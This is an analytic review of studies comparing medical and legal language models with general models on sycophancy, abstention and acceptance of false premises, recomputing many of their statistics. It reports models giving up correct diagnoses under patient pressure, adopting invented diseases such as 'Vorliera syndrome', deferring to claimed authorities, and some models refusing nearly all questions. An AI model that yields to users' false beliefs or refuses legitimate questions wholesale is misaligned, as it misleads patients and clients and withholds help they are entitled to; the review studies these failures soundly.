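This matches the p-value that Kim, Jeong and colleagues report, but their effect size does not fit. They give a rank-biserial correlation with a magnitude of 0.64. This measure is the share of pairs won by one group minus the share won by the other, so with U = 27 it should be

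r = 27/28 − 1/28 ≈ 0.93

A correlation of 0.64 would correspond to U = 23 and a p-value of about 0.11, which researchers would not usually call significant. The reported U and p agree with each other, so the effect size is more likely the mistake. If so, the two groups were more clearly separated than the reported effect size indicates.

The test can't show why the medical and general models were separated. If the medical models were also the oldest or smallest, sorting the models by age or size would give much the same result. In an earlier version of the study, the medical models were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlpaCare-13B, all based on Meta's Llama family, and MedAlpaca dates from 2023. The general models included GPT-4o, o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came out between May 2024 and early 2025. The test also treats the 11 models as independent, although models from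 the same developer are likely to share training data and methods.

The hallucination scores also measure more than skepticism of false premises. Kim, Jeong and colleagues used Med-HALT, a medical benchmark with several kinds of task. In one, models are given nonsensical questions, which is close to a test of false premises. In another, they must recognize that none of the offered answers is correct, and in a third, they judge a suggested answer that may be wrong. But the benchmark also includes tasks such as giving a paper's web address from its title, where a model can hallucinate an address without accepting anything false from the user.

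Kim, Jeong and colleagues argue that broad language understanding and reasoning matter more for reliability than medical data. In *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) go further, repeating the medians and p-value as an indication that narrow fine-tuning can cause confabulation through overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. Neither paper varied the fine-tuning while holding the rest of the model constant, which would be needed to support that claim.

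### Detecting false answers

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had models judge answers to medical research questions instead of writing their own. The benchmark has 10,000 questions, each with a correct answer and a false one written by a language model. Without further information, nine general models had an average F1 of 0.533 and four medical models averaged 0.522. When the researchers also supplied the relevant passage from the medical literature, the averages rose to 0.784 for the general models and 0.660 for the medical ones. The researchers left GPT-4o out of the general average because of its size.

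"False" answers here include true statements that don't answer the question. About 76% of the false answers are classed as misinterpretation of the question. In the example given, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function. A model that misses this mismatch has made a reading error rather than accepted a false medical claim.

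The way Pandit and colleagues selected false answers also put some general models at a disadvantage. They kept a false answer if it fooled at least one of GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and classed it as hard if it fooled all three. If repeated attempts failed, they used the candidate closest to the correct answer. They then tested the same three models on the finished benchmark. Without the passage, medical models did better than general ones on the hard answers, averaging 0.449 against 0.412. But this might only mean that errors chosen to fool those three models did not fool others as easily.

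The F1 scores combine misses and false alarms, but the published precision P makes it possible to separate them:

challenge rate = (F1 × P) / (2P − F1)

false-alarm rate = challenge rate × (1 − P) / P

The second formula assumes that half the answers shown to the models were false. The table shows the results of both formulas for the four medical models and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model of similar size.

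| Model | F1 | Challenge rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | Difference with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

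UltraMedical has a higher F1 than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from the same family, but it flags more true answers as well as more false ones and is no better at distinguishing them. Med42 flags fewer of both and has the lowest F1 in the table, yet with the passage it distinguishes them better than the general Llama does. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM perform close to chance with or without the passage.

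BioMistral and OpenBioLLM account for much of the medical group's poor average. With the passage, the four general models with 7 to 9 billion parameters average an F1 of 0.82. The four medical models, which are about the same size, average 0.66, or 0.785 without those two. OpenBioLLM did worse with the passage than without it. A model that can't use information it is given may have trouble following instructions in general, which is a different problem from a tendency to accept false claims.

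### Size, age and base model

In the Mount Sinai study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. If medical models tend to be smaller, size alone could make them look more credulous. Suppose every small model, medical or general, accepts 45% of false claims and every large one accepts 25%. If 80% of the medical models and 40% of the general ones are small, the medical average is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 25 = 41% and the general average is 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 25 = 33%. The medical models appear eight points worse even though medical training has no effect in this example.

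Science-Based Medicine reports that gpt-oss-20B, a mid-sized general model, had the lowest practical susceptibility in the study, and suggests that thorough safety training matters more than scale. Medical models can also fall behind because newer models have overtaken the ones they are built on. heise online's *Medicine* reports that leading general models beat medical systems in a separate comparison, and that the researchers suspected larger training datasets and faster development cycles were the reason. Physicians who reviewed the answers found no statistically significant difference in safety.

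A medical model might be more skeptical than the weak base model it was built on but less skeptical than a newer general model. The surveys therefore can't show that medical training reduces skepticism, or rule out that it increases it.

### Giving in and admitting uncertainty

Surveys of sycophancy offer little support for the claim either. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged the diagnoses of ten models over four turns of conversation, but all ten were general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its original diagnosis through all four challenges in 94.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 4.7%. Because general models differ this much, medical models could look firm or compliant in a survey depending on which general models they were compared with.

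Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, tested 13 models, three of them medical, in 15 languages. They scored sycophancy by how much closer a reply was to an unsycophantic answer than to a sycophantic one, measured by text similarity. They report that medical models scored lowest, but the differences were tiny. In the languages with the most training data, scores ranged from 0.008 to 0.060. UltraMedical scored 0.033, slightly above GPT-4o mini, and a small general model, Qwen-2-1.5B, scored lowest.

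The same study found a much larger difference in abstention. The researchers told the models not to answer multiple-choice questions when unsure. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, the three medical models abstained on 40% to 42% of the questions, while the ten general models abstained on 71% to 95%. Size can't explain this, because two small general models, Qwen-2-1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, abstained on 71% and 74%. The medical models might instead have been worse at following the added instruction. A high abstention rate is not always a good sign, since a model that abstained on every question would score 100%.

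Pandit and colleagues added a "not sure" option to their test and also concluded that medical models rarely admit uncertainty. OpenBioLLM and BioMistral gave a definite answer more than 99% of the time, compared with 28% for Qwen2.5-14B. But in the Llama-3.1 family, the medical model, UltraMedical, gave a definite answer only 69.7% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

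A hospital choosing among these models would still be safer with one of the best general models than with most of the medical ones, whatever caused the gap. The surveys also show that medical training does not reliably make a model skeptical. The strongest evidence that this training might do harm is the low abstention rates in CLINIC, where much smaller general models did better, but UltraMedical's results in MedHallu suggest the opposite.

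Mo and colleagues tested one medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, alongside its base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The medical model was no more sensitive to the bowling balls and poisons than the general models were. However, the general models almost never objected to the altered trial reports, so a medical model had little room to do worse. Mo and colleagues also tried Asclepius and OpenBioLLM, but dropped both because the models couldn't handle long enough inputs or didn't follow instructions consistently.

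## Medical models compared with the models they were built from

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found that Google's medical model MedGemma-27B gives up its diagnoses under pressure much less often than Gemma-3-27B, a general model that shares its base. This is the strongest evidence so far that medical training can make a model harder to mislead. The two models have the same size and architecture, so these can't explain the gap, though they might explain the one between 76.6% and 51.3% in the hallucination survey. Comparisons of medical image models suggest that medical training makes models easier to mislead, but most of their medical models are older or less closely matched to the general models.

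### A patient who disputes the diagnosis

The study used 1,391 cases: 527 from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and 864 from DiagnosisArena, a harder set of case reports. The researchers rewrote each case as a patient's own account. The model under test read the account and listed the five most likely diagnoses in order, rating its confidence in each from 1 to 5. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, then played the patient for three more turns. In most conversations, the patient repeated a belief about the diagnosis more forcefully each time but added no symptoms or test results.

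The researchers varied how wrong the patient's belief was. The patient could propose the correct diagnosis, a close alternative (one of the wrong options from the original question), an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". They also used four patient personas. One had read about the disease online, one couldn't bear the model's diagnosis, one had consulted other AI systems, and one claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing. Together, the nine models agreed most often with the last persona, in 43.0% of conversations, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the others.

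Two other personas served as controls. One accepted the diagnosis and asked practical questions. The other kept asking whether the model was sure, without naming an alternative.

In one conversation, a man who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years described breathlessness and an abnormal chest X-ray. Gemma-3-27B correctly ranked silicosis first, with a confidence of 5. The patient replied that silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether he might have Vorliera syndrome, which does not exist. Gemma immediately moved Vorliera syndrome to the top of its list with a confidence of 4, and raised its confidence to 5 a turn later.

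The table shows how often each model's leading diagnosis had changed by the end of the conversation. The figures for the unrelated disease, the unrelated organ and the invented disease are calculated from the study's separate results for the two sets of cases.

| What the patient did | Gemma-3-27B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked practical questions only | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Expressed doubt without naming an alternative | 91.5% | 40.5% |
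| Proposed a close alternative | 79.2% | 48.3% |
| Proposed an unrelated disease | 63.1% | 30.8% |
| Blamed an unrelated organ | 69.3% | 33.0% |
| Proposed an invented disease | 67.8% | 30.8% |

Gemma adopted the invented disease the patient wanted in 50.0% of conversations, and MedGemma did so in 26.2%. In the other conversations where the diagnosis changed, the model moved to a third diagnosis.

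The adoption rate depends partly on how the researchers matched names. Gemma sometimes attached a real disease's name to the invented one, as in the silicosis case, where it listed "Vorliera Syndrome (Hypersensitivity Pneumonitis)". A stricter rule that didn't count such answers would lower Gemma's adoption rate on the MedQA cases by 17.8 points. Since MedQA cases make up 38% of the total, this alone would lower the overall rate by about 7 points, to 43%, still well above MedGemma's.

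Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, because each model was tested in about 27,800 conversations for each kind of belief (1,391 cases, each run five times with each of four personas).

### Better diagnosis or greater resistance

MedGemma also started with better diagnoses. Its leading diagnosis was right in 46.4% of the MedQA cases, compared with 40.2% for Gemma. After three turns of pressure toward a close alternative, MedGemma had lost 17.1 points of accuracy and Gemma had lost 31.9. To see how much the better start mattered, accuracy after the conversation can be approximated as a product:

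accuracy after ≈ accuracy before × share of correct diagnoses kept

MedGemma started with 46.4% of diagnoses correct and kept 60.3% of those, which gives a final accuracy of 28.0%. Gemma started with 40.2% correct and kept 17.7% of those, which gives 7.1%. The measured final accuracies were slightly higher, at 29.4% and 8.1%, because a few wrong diagnoses became right. If Gemma had started at 46.4% but still kept only 17.7% of its correct diagnoses, its calculated accuracy would have risen from 7.1% to 8.2%. MedGemma's better start alone therefore explains only about one of the 21 points between the two calculated accuracies.

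Even among diagnoses with the top confidence rating, MedGemma abandoned a smaller share than Gemma did. When the patient proposed something else, Gemma abandoned 66.0% of these diagnoses and MedGemma abandoned 31.4%. When the patient only expressed doubt, the figures were 89.9% and 26.7%. Medical knowledge could have helped indirectly by making MedGemma more certain of its diagnoses, but then the gap should have shrunk in this comparison.

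These ratings are a poor measure of certainty because the models rated nearly every leading diagnosis 4 or 5. The researchers therefore also measured certainty from token probabilities on the MedQA cases. They calculated the probability each model assigned to its leading diagnosis, relative to the other candidates, before it wrote anything. They then compared the fifth of conversations in which each model was least certain with the fifth in which it was most certain.

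| Leading diagnoses abandoned | Gemma-3-27B, least certain | Gemma-3-27B, most certain | MedGemma-27B, least certain | MedGemma-27B, most certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient expressed doubt only | 95.2% | 80.9% | 57.0% | 19.0% |
| Patient proposed a wrong belief | 76.7% | 68.1% | 38.4% | 31.2% |

When patients objected, MedGemma kept the fifth of its diagnoses it was least certain of more often than Gemma kept the fifth it was most certain of. The fifths were defined separately for each model, so greater certainty could explain this only if MedGemma's least certain diagnoses were still more certain than Gemma's most certain ones, which seems unlikely. The difference is therefore mostly due to MedGemma being less responsive to patients' objections.

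Knowledge still seems to somewhat influence when MedGemma resists. When the patient only expressed doubt, MedGemma abandoned its least certain diagnoses three times as often as its most certain ones, while Gemma abandoned most diagnoses in both groups. MedGemma may be better at acting on the knowledge it already has.

A model could also resist wrong suggestions by ignoring everything patients suggest, which would be no improvement when the patient is right. The conversations in which the patient proposed the correct diagnosis help to rule this out for MedGemma. Gemma adopted the correct diagnosis only 1.4 points more often than a close but wrong one. It was one of three models that showed little or no such difference, and MedGemma was not one of them.

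### What one pair can show

Gemma-3-27B was unusually easy to sway. It lost more accuracy on the MedQA cases than any of the other eight models, so it had more room to improve than most. MedGemma was harder to sway than this base model but easier to sway than newer general models. Qwen3.5-27B, a general model of the same size, changed its leading diagnosis in about 34% of close-alternative conversations, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so in 39.9%. The surveys and this matched comparison can therefore both be right.

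Some of the study's cases may also have been in MedGemma's training data, which included MedQA questions. On the MedQA cases, a close alternative changed Gemma's diagnosis 38 percentage points more often than MedGemma's. On DiagnosisArena, which is not among MedGemma's listed training datasets, the gap was 26.5 points. This overlap might therefore explain part of the gap on MedQA, but it can't explain the whole effect.

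Another limit is that the patients were simulated, and their accounts contained more clinical detail than a real patient would probably give. The researchers also turned off the models' optional thinking modes, in which a model reasons at length before answering, so the results may not hold when models use them.

The scoring also covered only the ranked diagnoses, not the written replies, so a model could score well by leaving its list unchanged without telling the patient that Vorliera syndrome does not exist. The study therefore shows that MedGemma changes its diagnoses less in response to false beliefs, but it does not show whether the model challenges those beliefs more.

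### What MedGemma's training might have contributed

The *MedGemma Technical Report* describes the text model's post-training as Gemma 3's own recipe with medical data added. This suggests that Google gave MedGemma and the Gemma assistant similar assistant training from the same pretrained model, rather than training a finished assistant further on medicine alone. The general examples in MedGemma's training could have preserved behaviors that purely medical training might have weakened. MedGemma also scored only slightly below Gemma on general benchmarks.

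MedGemma's teacher, a large general assistant, supplied both written answers and logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token. Logits carry more information than written answers because they show how strongly the teacher preferred one token to another. If the teacher was good at holding to well-supported answers, MedGemma might have picked up some of that ability.

A less obvious explanation is the content of the medical data. About 1% of the nearly 400,000 questions came from two collections of consumer health questions. None of the listed text datasets is described as containing patients who dispute a diagnosis, so if MedGemma learned any resistance from this data, it probably did so indirectly.

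The comparison can't separate these possibilities. That would take a control sibling, trained with the same teacher on an equal number of general questions.

### Image models and false premises

Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, found that medical vision-language models did worse than general ones of similar size. They tested the models, which answer questions about images, on 1,000 questions about CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, heart tracings and tissue samples. A quarter of the questions were ordinary. The rest came with an image of the wrong type, contained a false assumption, or made an explicit false claim about the image.

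LLaVA-Med, a medical version of the general model LLaVA, answered none of the 250 false-assumption questions correctly, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general model of the same size, answered 130. On explicit false claims, LLaVA-Med was right 7 times out of 250 and LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 44 times.

LLaVA-Med's developers built it from the LLaVA series, though not necessarily from this version of LLaVA-1.5, so the pair is close to matched. But LLaVA-Med also did much worse on the ordinary questions, getting 22.8% right compared with 42.8% for LLaVA-1.5, so its problem is wider than a failure to challenge false assumptions. Random guessing would have produced some correct answers among the 250 false-assumption questions, so LLaVA-Med's score of zero suggests that it either consistently went along with the assumption or didn't give usable answers.

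Cao and Peng also compared MedGemma-4B with Qwen3-VL-4B. The medical model handled 2.4% of the false assumptions correctly, while the general model handled 74.8% correctly. In one respect, this gap is better evidence about skepticism, because MedGemma-4B answered 51.2% of the ordinary questions correctly. It could interpret many of the images but almost never objected to a false assumption about them.

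However, these two models come from different families, and Cao and Peng did not test Gemma-3-4B, the general model closest to MedGemma-4B. Gemma-3-4B accepted more than 60% of the false claims in the Mount Sinai survey, so MedGemma-4B could have inherited its weakness. According to the technical report, both 4B models also had difficulty following instructions in a simulated clinic.

MedGemma-27B's results weaken the case that medical training generally makes models less skeptical of false premises. It scored 51.2% on the ordinary questions, the same as MedGemma-4B, but handled 70.0% of the false assumptions correctly. It also did slightly better than Qwen3-VL-4B on explicit false claims, at 21.2% to 19.6%. Some general models also did poorly on false assumptions. Qwen2-VL-7B handled only 20.0% of them correctly, despite getting 55.6% of the ordinary questions right.

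Cao and Peng conclude that fine-tuning on medical data may add knowledge without preserving resistance to misleading questions. Their results fit this for LLaVA-Med but can't establish it for MedGemma without a test of Gemma.

### A model that repeats the user's answer

LLaVA-Med also did badly when a user suggested a wrong answer. In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 2,122 multiple-choice questions about medical images and added a suggestion of a wrong option from a patient, a medical student or a physician. LLaVA-Med chose the suggested option 98.75% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5-7B chose it 55.39% of the time.

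This measure counts a match even if the model would have chosen the same wrong option without the suggestion. A model that knows little will therefore seem more sycophantic. LLaVA-Med answered 32.75% of the questions correctly when no answer was suggested, compared with 43.45% for LLaVA-1.5.

Even so, weak knowledge can't explain LLaVA-Med's result. An answer can't be correct and also match a wrong suggestion, so the share of questions on which a model abandoned a correct answer must be at least

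sycophancy rate + accuracy without a suggestion − 100%

For LLaVA-Med this is 98.75 + 32.75 − 100 = 31.5%, so the suggestions overturned at least 96% of its correct answers. For LLaVA-1.5 the sum is slightly below zero, so we can't tell from these two figures alone whether it abandoned any correct answers. Yuan and colleagues also measured how often answers changed and report that the results were consistent with their sycophancy scores.

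Yuan and colleagues attribute the medical models' poor results mainly to irrelevant answers caused by a failure to follow instructions. That doesn't quite fit LLaVA-Med's 98.75% rate of agreement with the user, because an irrelevant answer would count as an error but not as agreement. LLaVA-Med may instead have been repeating whichever option the prompt mentioned. If so, it would presumably have repeated correct suggestions just as often, but the paper reports its correction test only for proprietary models.

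Two of the four medical models followed the wrong suggestion more than 95% of the time, though Yuan and colleagues write that most did. RadFM followed it 77.15% of the time and MedDr 58.48%, about the same as GPT-4.1 (59.15%). Yuan and colleagues credit MedDr's lower rate to high-quality training data from medical image classification. That is plausible, but they did not compare MedDr with its base model or with a version trained on worse data.

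They also found less sycophancy in the medical specialties where models were more accurate, and propose that better knowledge would help models resist wrong suggestions. But part of that relationship comes from the scoring, because a model that makes more errors on its own is more likely to match a wrong suggestion by chance.

### Questions about an organ that does not exist

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tested older models on questions that all rested on a false premise. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex, and two general models wrote textbooks about it and 488 exam questions in English, with French translations. Two physicians who tried a sample of 100 questions scored 27%, about what guessing would produce, while the language models averaged 64%.

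Two medical models built from Mistral-7B, Meerkat and Internist, did better than Mistral-7B itself on the test's English questions. Meerkat's further training used only multiple-choice questions, while Internist's used a mixture of exam questions, textbooks and general data.

These higher scores suggest that the medical models learned to find the intended answer to an exam question without knowing the subject. They do not show that the models were more credulous, because the researchers scored each model by which of the four options it gave the highest probability, and no option said that the organ was fictional. A model that would have objected in conversation could not do so here.

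Further tests with DeepSeek-V3, a general model, showed how this can work. Given only the answer options, without the questions, the model still chose correctly 46.5% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. In its written reasoning, it sometimes favored answers because they were more specific than the others or resembled the correct answers in real exams. In one example, it described the condition as fictional but still chose an answer, as the task required, by applying general medical principles.

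Medical exam training could strengthen this habit, but the medical models' advantage over Mistral-7B did not carry over to the French questions. Griot and colleagues suggest this may reflect a lack of multilingual data in the further training. A habit learned from English exams might also fail to carry over to other settings, such as a daughter asking about her mother's flu.

A better test would include questions that a model should decline to answer. The MetaMedQA benchmark includes medical questions whose correct option is missing or whose answer can't be known. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* that the models had significant difficulty recognizing the limits of their knowledge and identifying questions with too little information. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) applies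 the benchmark to two general GPT models and argues that recognizing a missing answer, detecting an unknowable one and expressing well-judged confidence may be separate abilities. If so, medical training could improve one without changing the others, so a matched comparison would have to report each separately.

### How the pairs compare

The table includes Mo and colleagues' comparison of HuatuoGPT-o1-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on altered trial reports. It leaves out MedGemma-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B because they do not share a base model.

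The finding of improvement deserves more weight than the two findings of harm. Both findings of harm come from LLaVA-Med, a 2023 model that also had trouble with ordinary questions, while the finding of improvement comes from MedGemma, a newer and more capable model that was more closely matched to its comparison model. It is therefore hard to defend a general rule that medical training increases credulity. But the MedGemma result concerns giving in after a correct first answer. None of the text comparisons tested whether a medical model is more likely than its base to object to a false premise in an opening question, with true premises included to measure false alarms.

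| Medical model and general model | Behavior tested | Result for the medical model |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B and Gemma-3-27B | Keeping a diagnosis when a patient disputes it | Much more resistant |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Doubting trial reports about absurd or poisonous treatments | No more sensitive, but the general models almost never objected |
| LLaVA-Med and LLaVA-1.5-7B (close match) | Handling false assumptions and false claims about medical images | Much worse, and also worse on ordinary questions |
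| LLaVA-Med and LLaVA-1.5-7B (close match) | Resisting a user's wrong answer about a medical image | Much more compliant |
| Internist and Meerkat, each with Mistral-7B | Choosing the intended answer about an invented organ | Higher scores in English but not French, with no way to object |

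## Evidence from law, finance and code

Researchers have tested specialized models less in law, finance and programming than in medicine, and none of the main tests compares a specialized model with its own base model on both false and true premises. In the closest comparison, a legal model was much more likely than its base model to say it didn't know an answer. Most of the striking results in these fields, about imaginary court rulings, disputed financial figures and bugs that no longer exist, come from general models doing specialized work. These results show where language models are credulous, but not whether training in the field makes them more so.

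### Imaginary dissents and overrulings

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of false legal premises on four general models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They asked some questions about a judge's dissenting opinion in a real American case where that judge had not dissented, and others about the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision it has never overruled. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it supplied the requested information.

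In tests by Dahl and colleagues, the models often answered legal questions that rested on false premises, especially questions about lower-court cases. They accepted false claims that a case had been overruled more often than false claims that a judge had dissented. Dahl and colleagues worry most about people who represent themselves in court, because they may not realize that a question rests on a mistake.

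Llama 2 had by far the best score on false premises, rejecting almost all of them. But many of its replies about false dissents wrongly stated that the case or the judge did not exist. On ordinary questions about real cases, it gave false answers 88% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4. Like MediPhi, the medical model that refused almost everything, Llama 2 scored well on false premises because of a tendency that made it useless on true ones. The researchers could detect this because they had also asked the models whether real cases existed.

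They also argue that the right amount of doubt depends on the user. A model that sticks closely to its prompt will repeat a user's error, while one that puts the facts first will sometimes depart from what the user asked for. Putting the facts first may be safest for people without a lawyer. Lawyers are less likely to be misled, so a different balance might suit them.

### A legal model that abstains more

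*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) compared Mistral-7B, a general model, with SaulLM, a version of it trained further on legal documents. Both models were given 8,920 questions about cases and legislation, such as who wrote the majority opinion in *Lau v. Nichols*. In the main version of the test, the prompt included five worked examples and an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model couldn't answer correctly. Of the questions each model attempted, SaulLM got 81.2% right and Mistral-7B got 63.0% right.

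The gap arose mostly because SaulLM abstained more often, not because it knew more law. When the prompt did not mention abstaining, SaulLM got 62.9% of its answers right and Mistral got 60.0%. When the prompt did mention it, SaulLM abstained on 39.8% of the questions and Mistral on only 5.8%. SaulLM then gave fewer correct answers than Mistral (48.9% of all questions compared with 59.4%), but also far fewer wrong ones (11.3% compared with 34.8%).

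Comparing the two prompts gives an estimate of how well each model chose when to abstain:

share of errors withheld = (errors without the option − errors with the option) / errors without the option

For SaulLM, this is (37.1 − 11.3) / 37.1, or 69.5%. The same calculation for its correct answers gives (62.9 − 48.9) / 62.9, or 22.3%. These estimates assume that the option to abstain did not otherwise change the models' answers. The table also includes a version of the test without worked examples.

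| Model and prompt | Errors withheld | Correct answers withheld | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM, five examples | 69.5% | 22.3% | 47 |
| Mistral-7B, five examples | 12.3% | 0.2% | 12 |
| SaulLM, no examples | 88.5% | 83.7% | 5 |
| Mistral-7B, no examples | 27.9% | 3.6% | 24 |

With five examples in the prompt, SaulLM abstained on most of the questions it would have gotten wrong and answered most of those it would have gotten right. Without the examples, it abstained on 85.6% of the questions, almost regardless of whether it would have been right, and Mistral was better at selecting which questions to answer. The legal model abstained more than Mistral under both prompts, but it selected questions well only with the examples. None of the five examples had "I don't know" as its answer, so they can't have directly shown SaulLM when to abstain.

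The legal documents may not be the only cause, because El Hamdani and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of each model, and differences in that tuning could also affect how readily a model abstains. SaulLM's answers were also closer to the expected format. When only exact matches with the reference answer counted and neither model had the option to abstain, SaulLM got 30.0% right and Mistral 4.0%. The 62.9% and 60.0% come from a more lenient rule that accepted any answer containing the right name.

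All of these questions had true premises. A model that can identify gaps in its knowledge may still fail to detect a faulty question, as Wagner's results on Reddit questions suggest. Answering "I don't know" also would not correct someone who asks about a dissent that nobody wrote. SaulLM's results are good evidence that specialized training need not make a model overconfident, but they provide little evidence about whether it would challenge a false premise.

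### Learning to cite the right law

Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, tested two general assistants before and after legal training meant to stop them from inventing Chinese statutes. GPT-4 Turbo wrote or revised answers to about 16,000 legal questions, using the text of real statutes. They trained the models first to imitate these answers, then to prefer them to the models' own answers that cited the law wrongly.

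The researchers then asked 1,988 new questions and counted a citation as correct only if the law's name, the article number and the content were all accurate. For GLM4-9B, the share of correct citations rose from 6.5% to 26.9% after the first stage and 38.4% after the second. For Qwen2-7B it rose from 7.5% to 24.2% and then 27.4%. Two existing legal models scored about 18%, and GPT-4o scored 16.0%.

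So legal training can add a lot of usable knowledge, which is the main reason to expect a specialized model to detect more errors. But even the best model got more than 60% of its citations wrong in some way. If a client mentions an article that doesn't exist, a model that recalls statutes this unreliably would often miss the error.

The second stage makes the model less likely to invent law, which is somewhat like training it in skepticism. Rejecting an article that a user has made up or misremembered is a different task, and Hu, Gan and colleagues did not test it. The trained models may also abstain less often, because every training question came with a full answer, but the researchers did not measure this.

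The preferred answers consisted largely of information that the models had not yet mastered. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts can damage a model's grasp of known ones. Here, a separate score for the truthfulness of legal claims showed no overall damage, rising from 8.5 to 9.1 out of 10 for GLM4 and from 8.6 to 9.2 for Qwen2. But an average can rise despite losses on particular facts, which Gekhman's team measured directly.

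### A judge's wrong opinion

*J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Farui, a legal model from Alibaba's cloud business, with four general models: GPT-3.5, Baichuan2-7B, ChatGLM3-6B and a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned in Chinese. Each model read descriptions of Chinese criminal cases and had to choose which of four similar crimes a defendant might be guilty of. The researchers added misleading material to the descriptions that pointed to one of the wrong crimes. For example, they inserted the statutes for that crime as a suggested reference, or wrote that a judge thought the defendant had committed it.

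They measured the share of its original accuracy that each model lost:

drop = 1 − (accuracy with the addition / accuracy without it)

Farui's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 55.5% with the judge's opinion, a relative drop of 34.6% (1 − 55.5/84.9). The table gives the results for the smaller of the study's two sets of cases.

| Misleading addition | Drop for Farui | Drops for the four general models |
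|---|---|---|
| Statutes for the wrong crime | 2.9% | 6.3% to 30.6% |
| A question that named the wrong crime | 10.7% | 16.0% to 27.0% |
| A schoolchild's opinion | 12.5% | 8.5% to 37.7% |
| A lawyer's opinion | 22.3% | 21.3% to 42.9% |
| A judge's opinion | 34.6% | 19.3% to 44.2% |

Farui was the hardest model to mislead with the wrong statutes. But the judge's opinion hurt it more than it hurt any general model except Llama 3, and almost three times as much as the schoolchild's opinion did. For the general models, the judge's opinion did between 1.2 and 2.3 times as much damage as the schoolchild's. (The paper's list of prompts swaps the sentences for judges and lawyers, so the 34.6% may belong to the lawyer. Farui would still be the most sensitive to the speaker's rank.)

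One would expect this pattern if legal training gave Farui both better knowledge of the law and more trust in legal authorities. It would know when a statute did not fit the facts, but would give too much weight to a judge. Another result points the same way. When the researchers added two example cases to the prompt, one for the correct crime and one for a similar crime, Farui became easier to mislead with details borrowed from the wrong crime, while the three general models in this test became harder to mislead. Farui's drop rose from 5.0% to 16.3% for details taken from other cases and from 12.1% to 27.3% for those taken from statutes.

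Hu, Liu and colleagues conclude that legal models are more robust than general ones and credit the additional legal training. But they tested only one legal model, Farui, which isn't enough to establish this, especially since they did not test the model it was built from. Farui might have inherited both its resistance to statutes and its deference to judges from that model. Its higher starting accuracy may also mean that it was more certain of its answers, and so less likely to change them in response to weak evidence.

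The test is also limited as evidence about false premises. The inserted statutes were real law that did not apply to the case, so a model could ignore them without rejecting anything false. Multiple-choice answers can't show whether a model would have told the user that the judge was wrong.

### Altered European law

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested the same seven general models on questions from different fields, although they describe the results in terms of "legal LLMs" and "medical LLMs". They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, such as by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered without any documents, with the true documents, and with documents altered to lead to a wrong answer, for example by changing the date on which a law took effect. The prompt said that the models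 could discount anything that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

The medical questions came from MedQA, with passages altered in comparable ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Law, no documents | Law, true documents | Law, altered documents | Medicine, altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
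| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

Random guessing would get about 25% right, so the altered legal documents misled every model except Llama. They overturned many answers the models had previously got right. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 62.6% without documents to 13.4% with altered ones, so it must have lost at least 79% of its correct answers.

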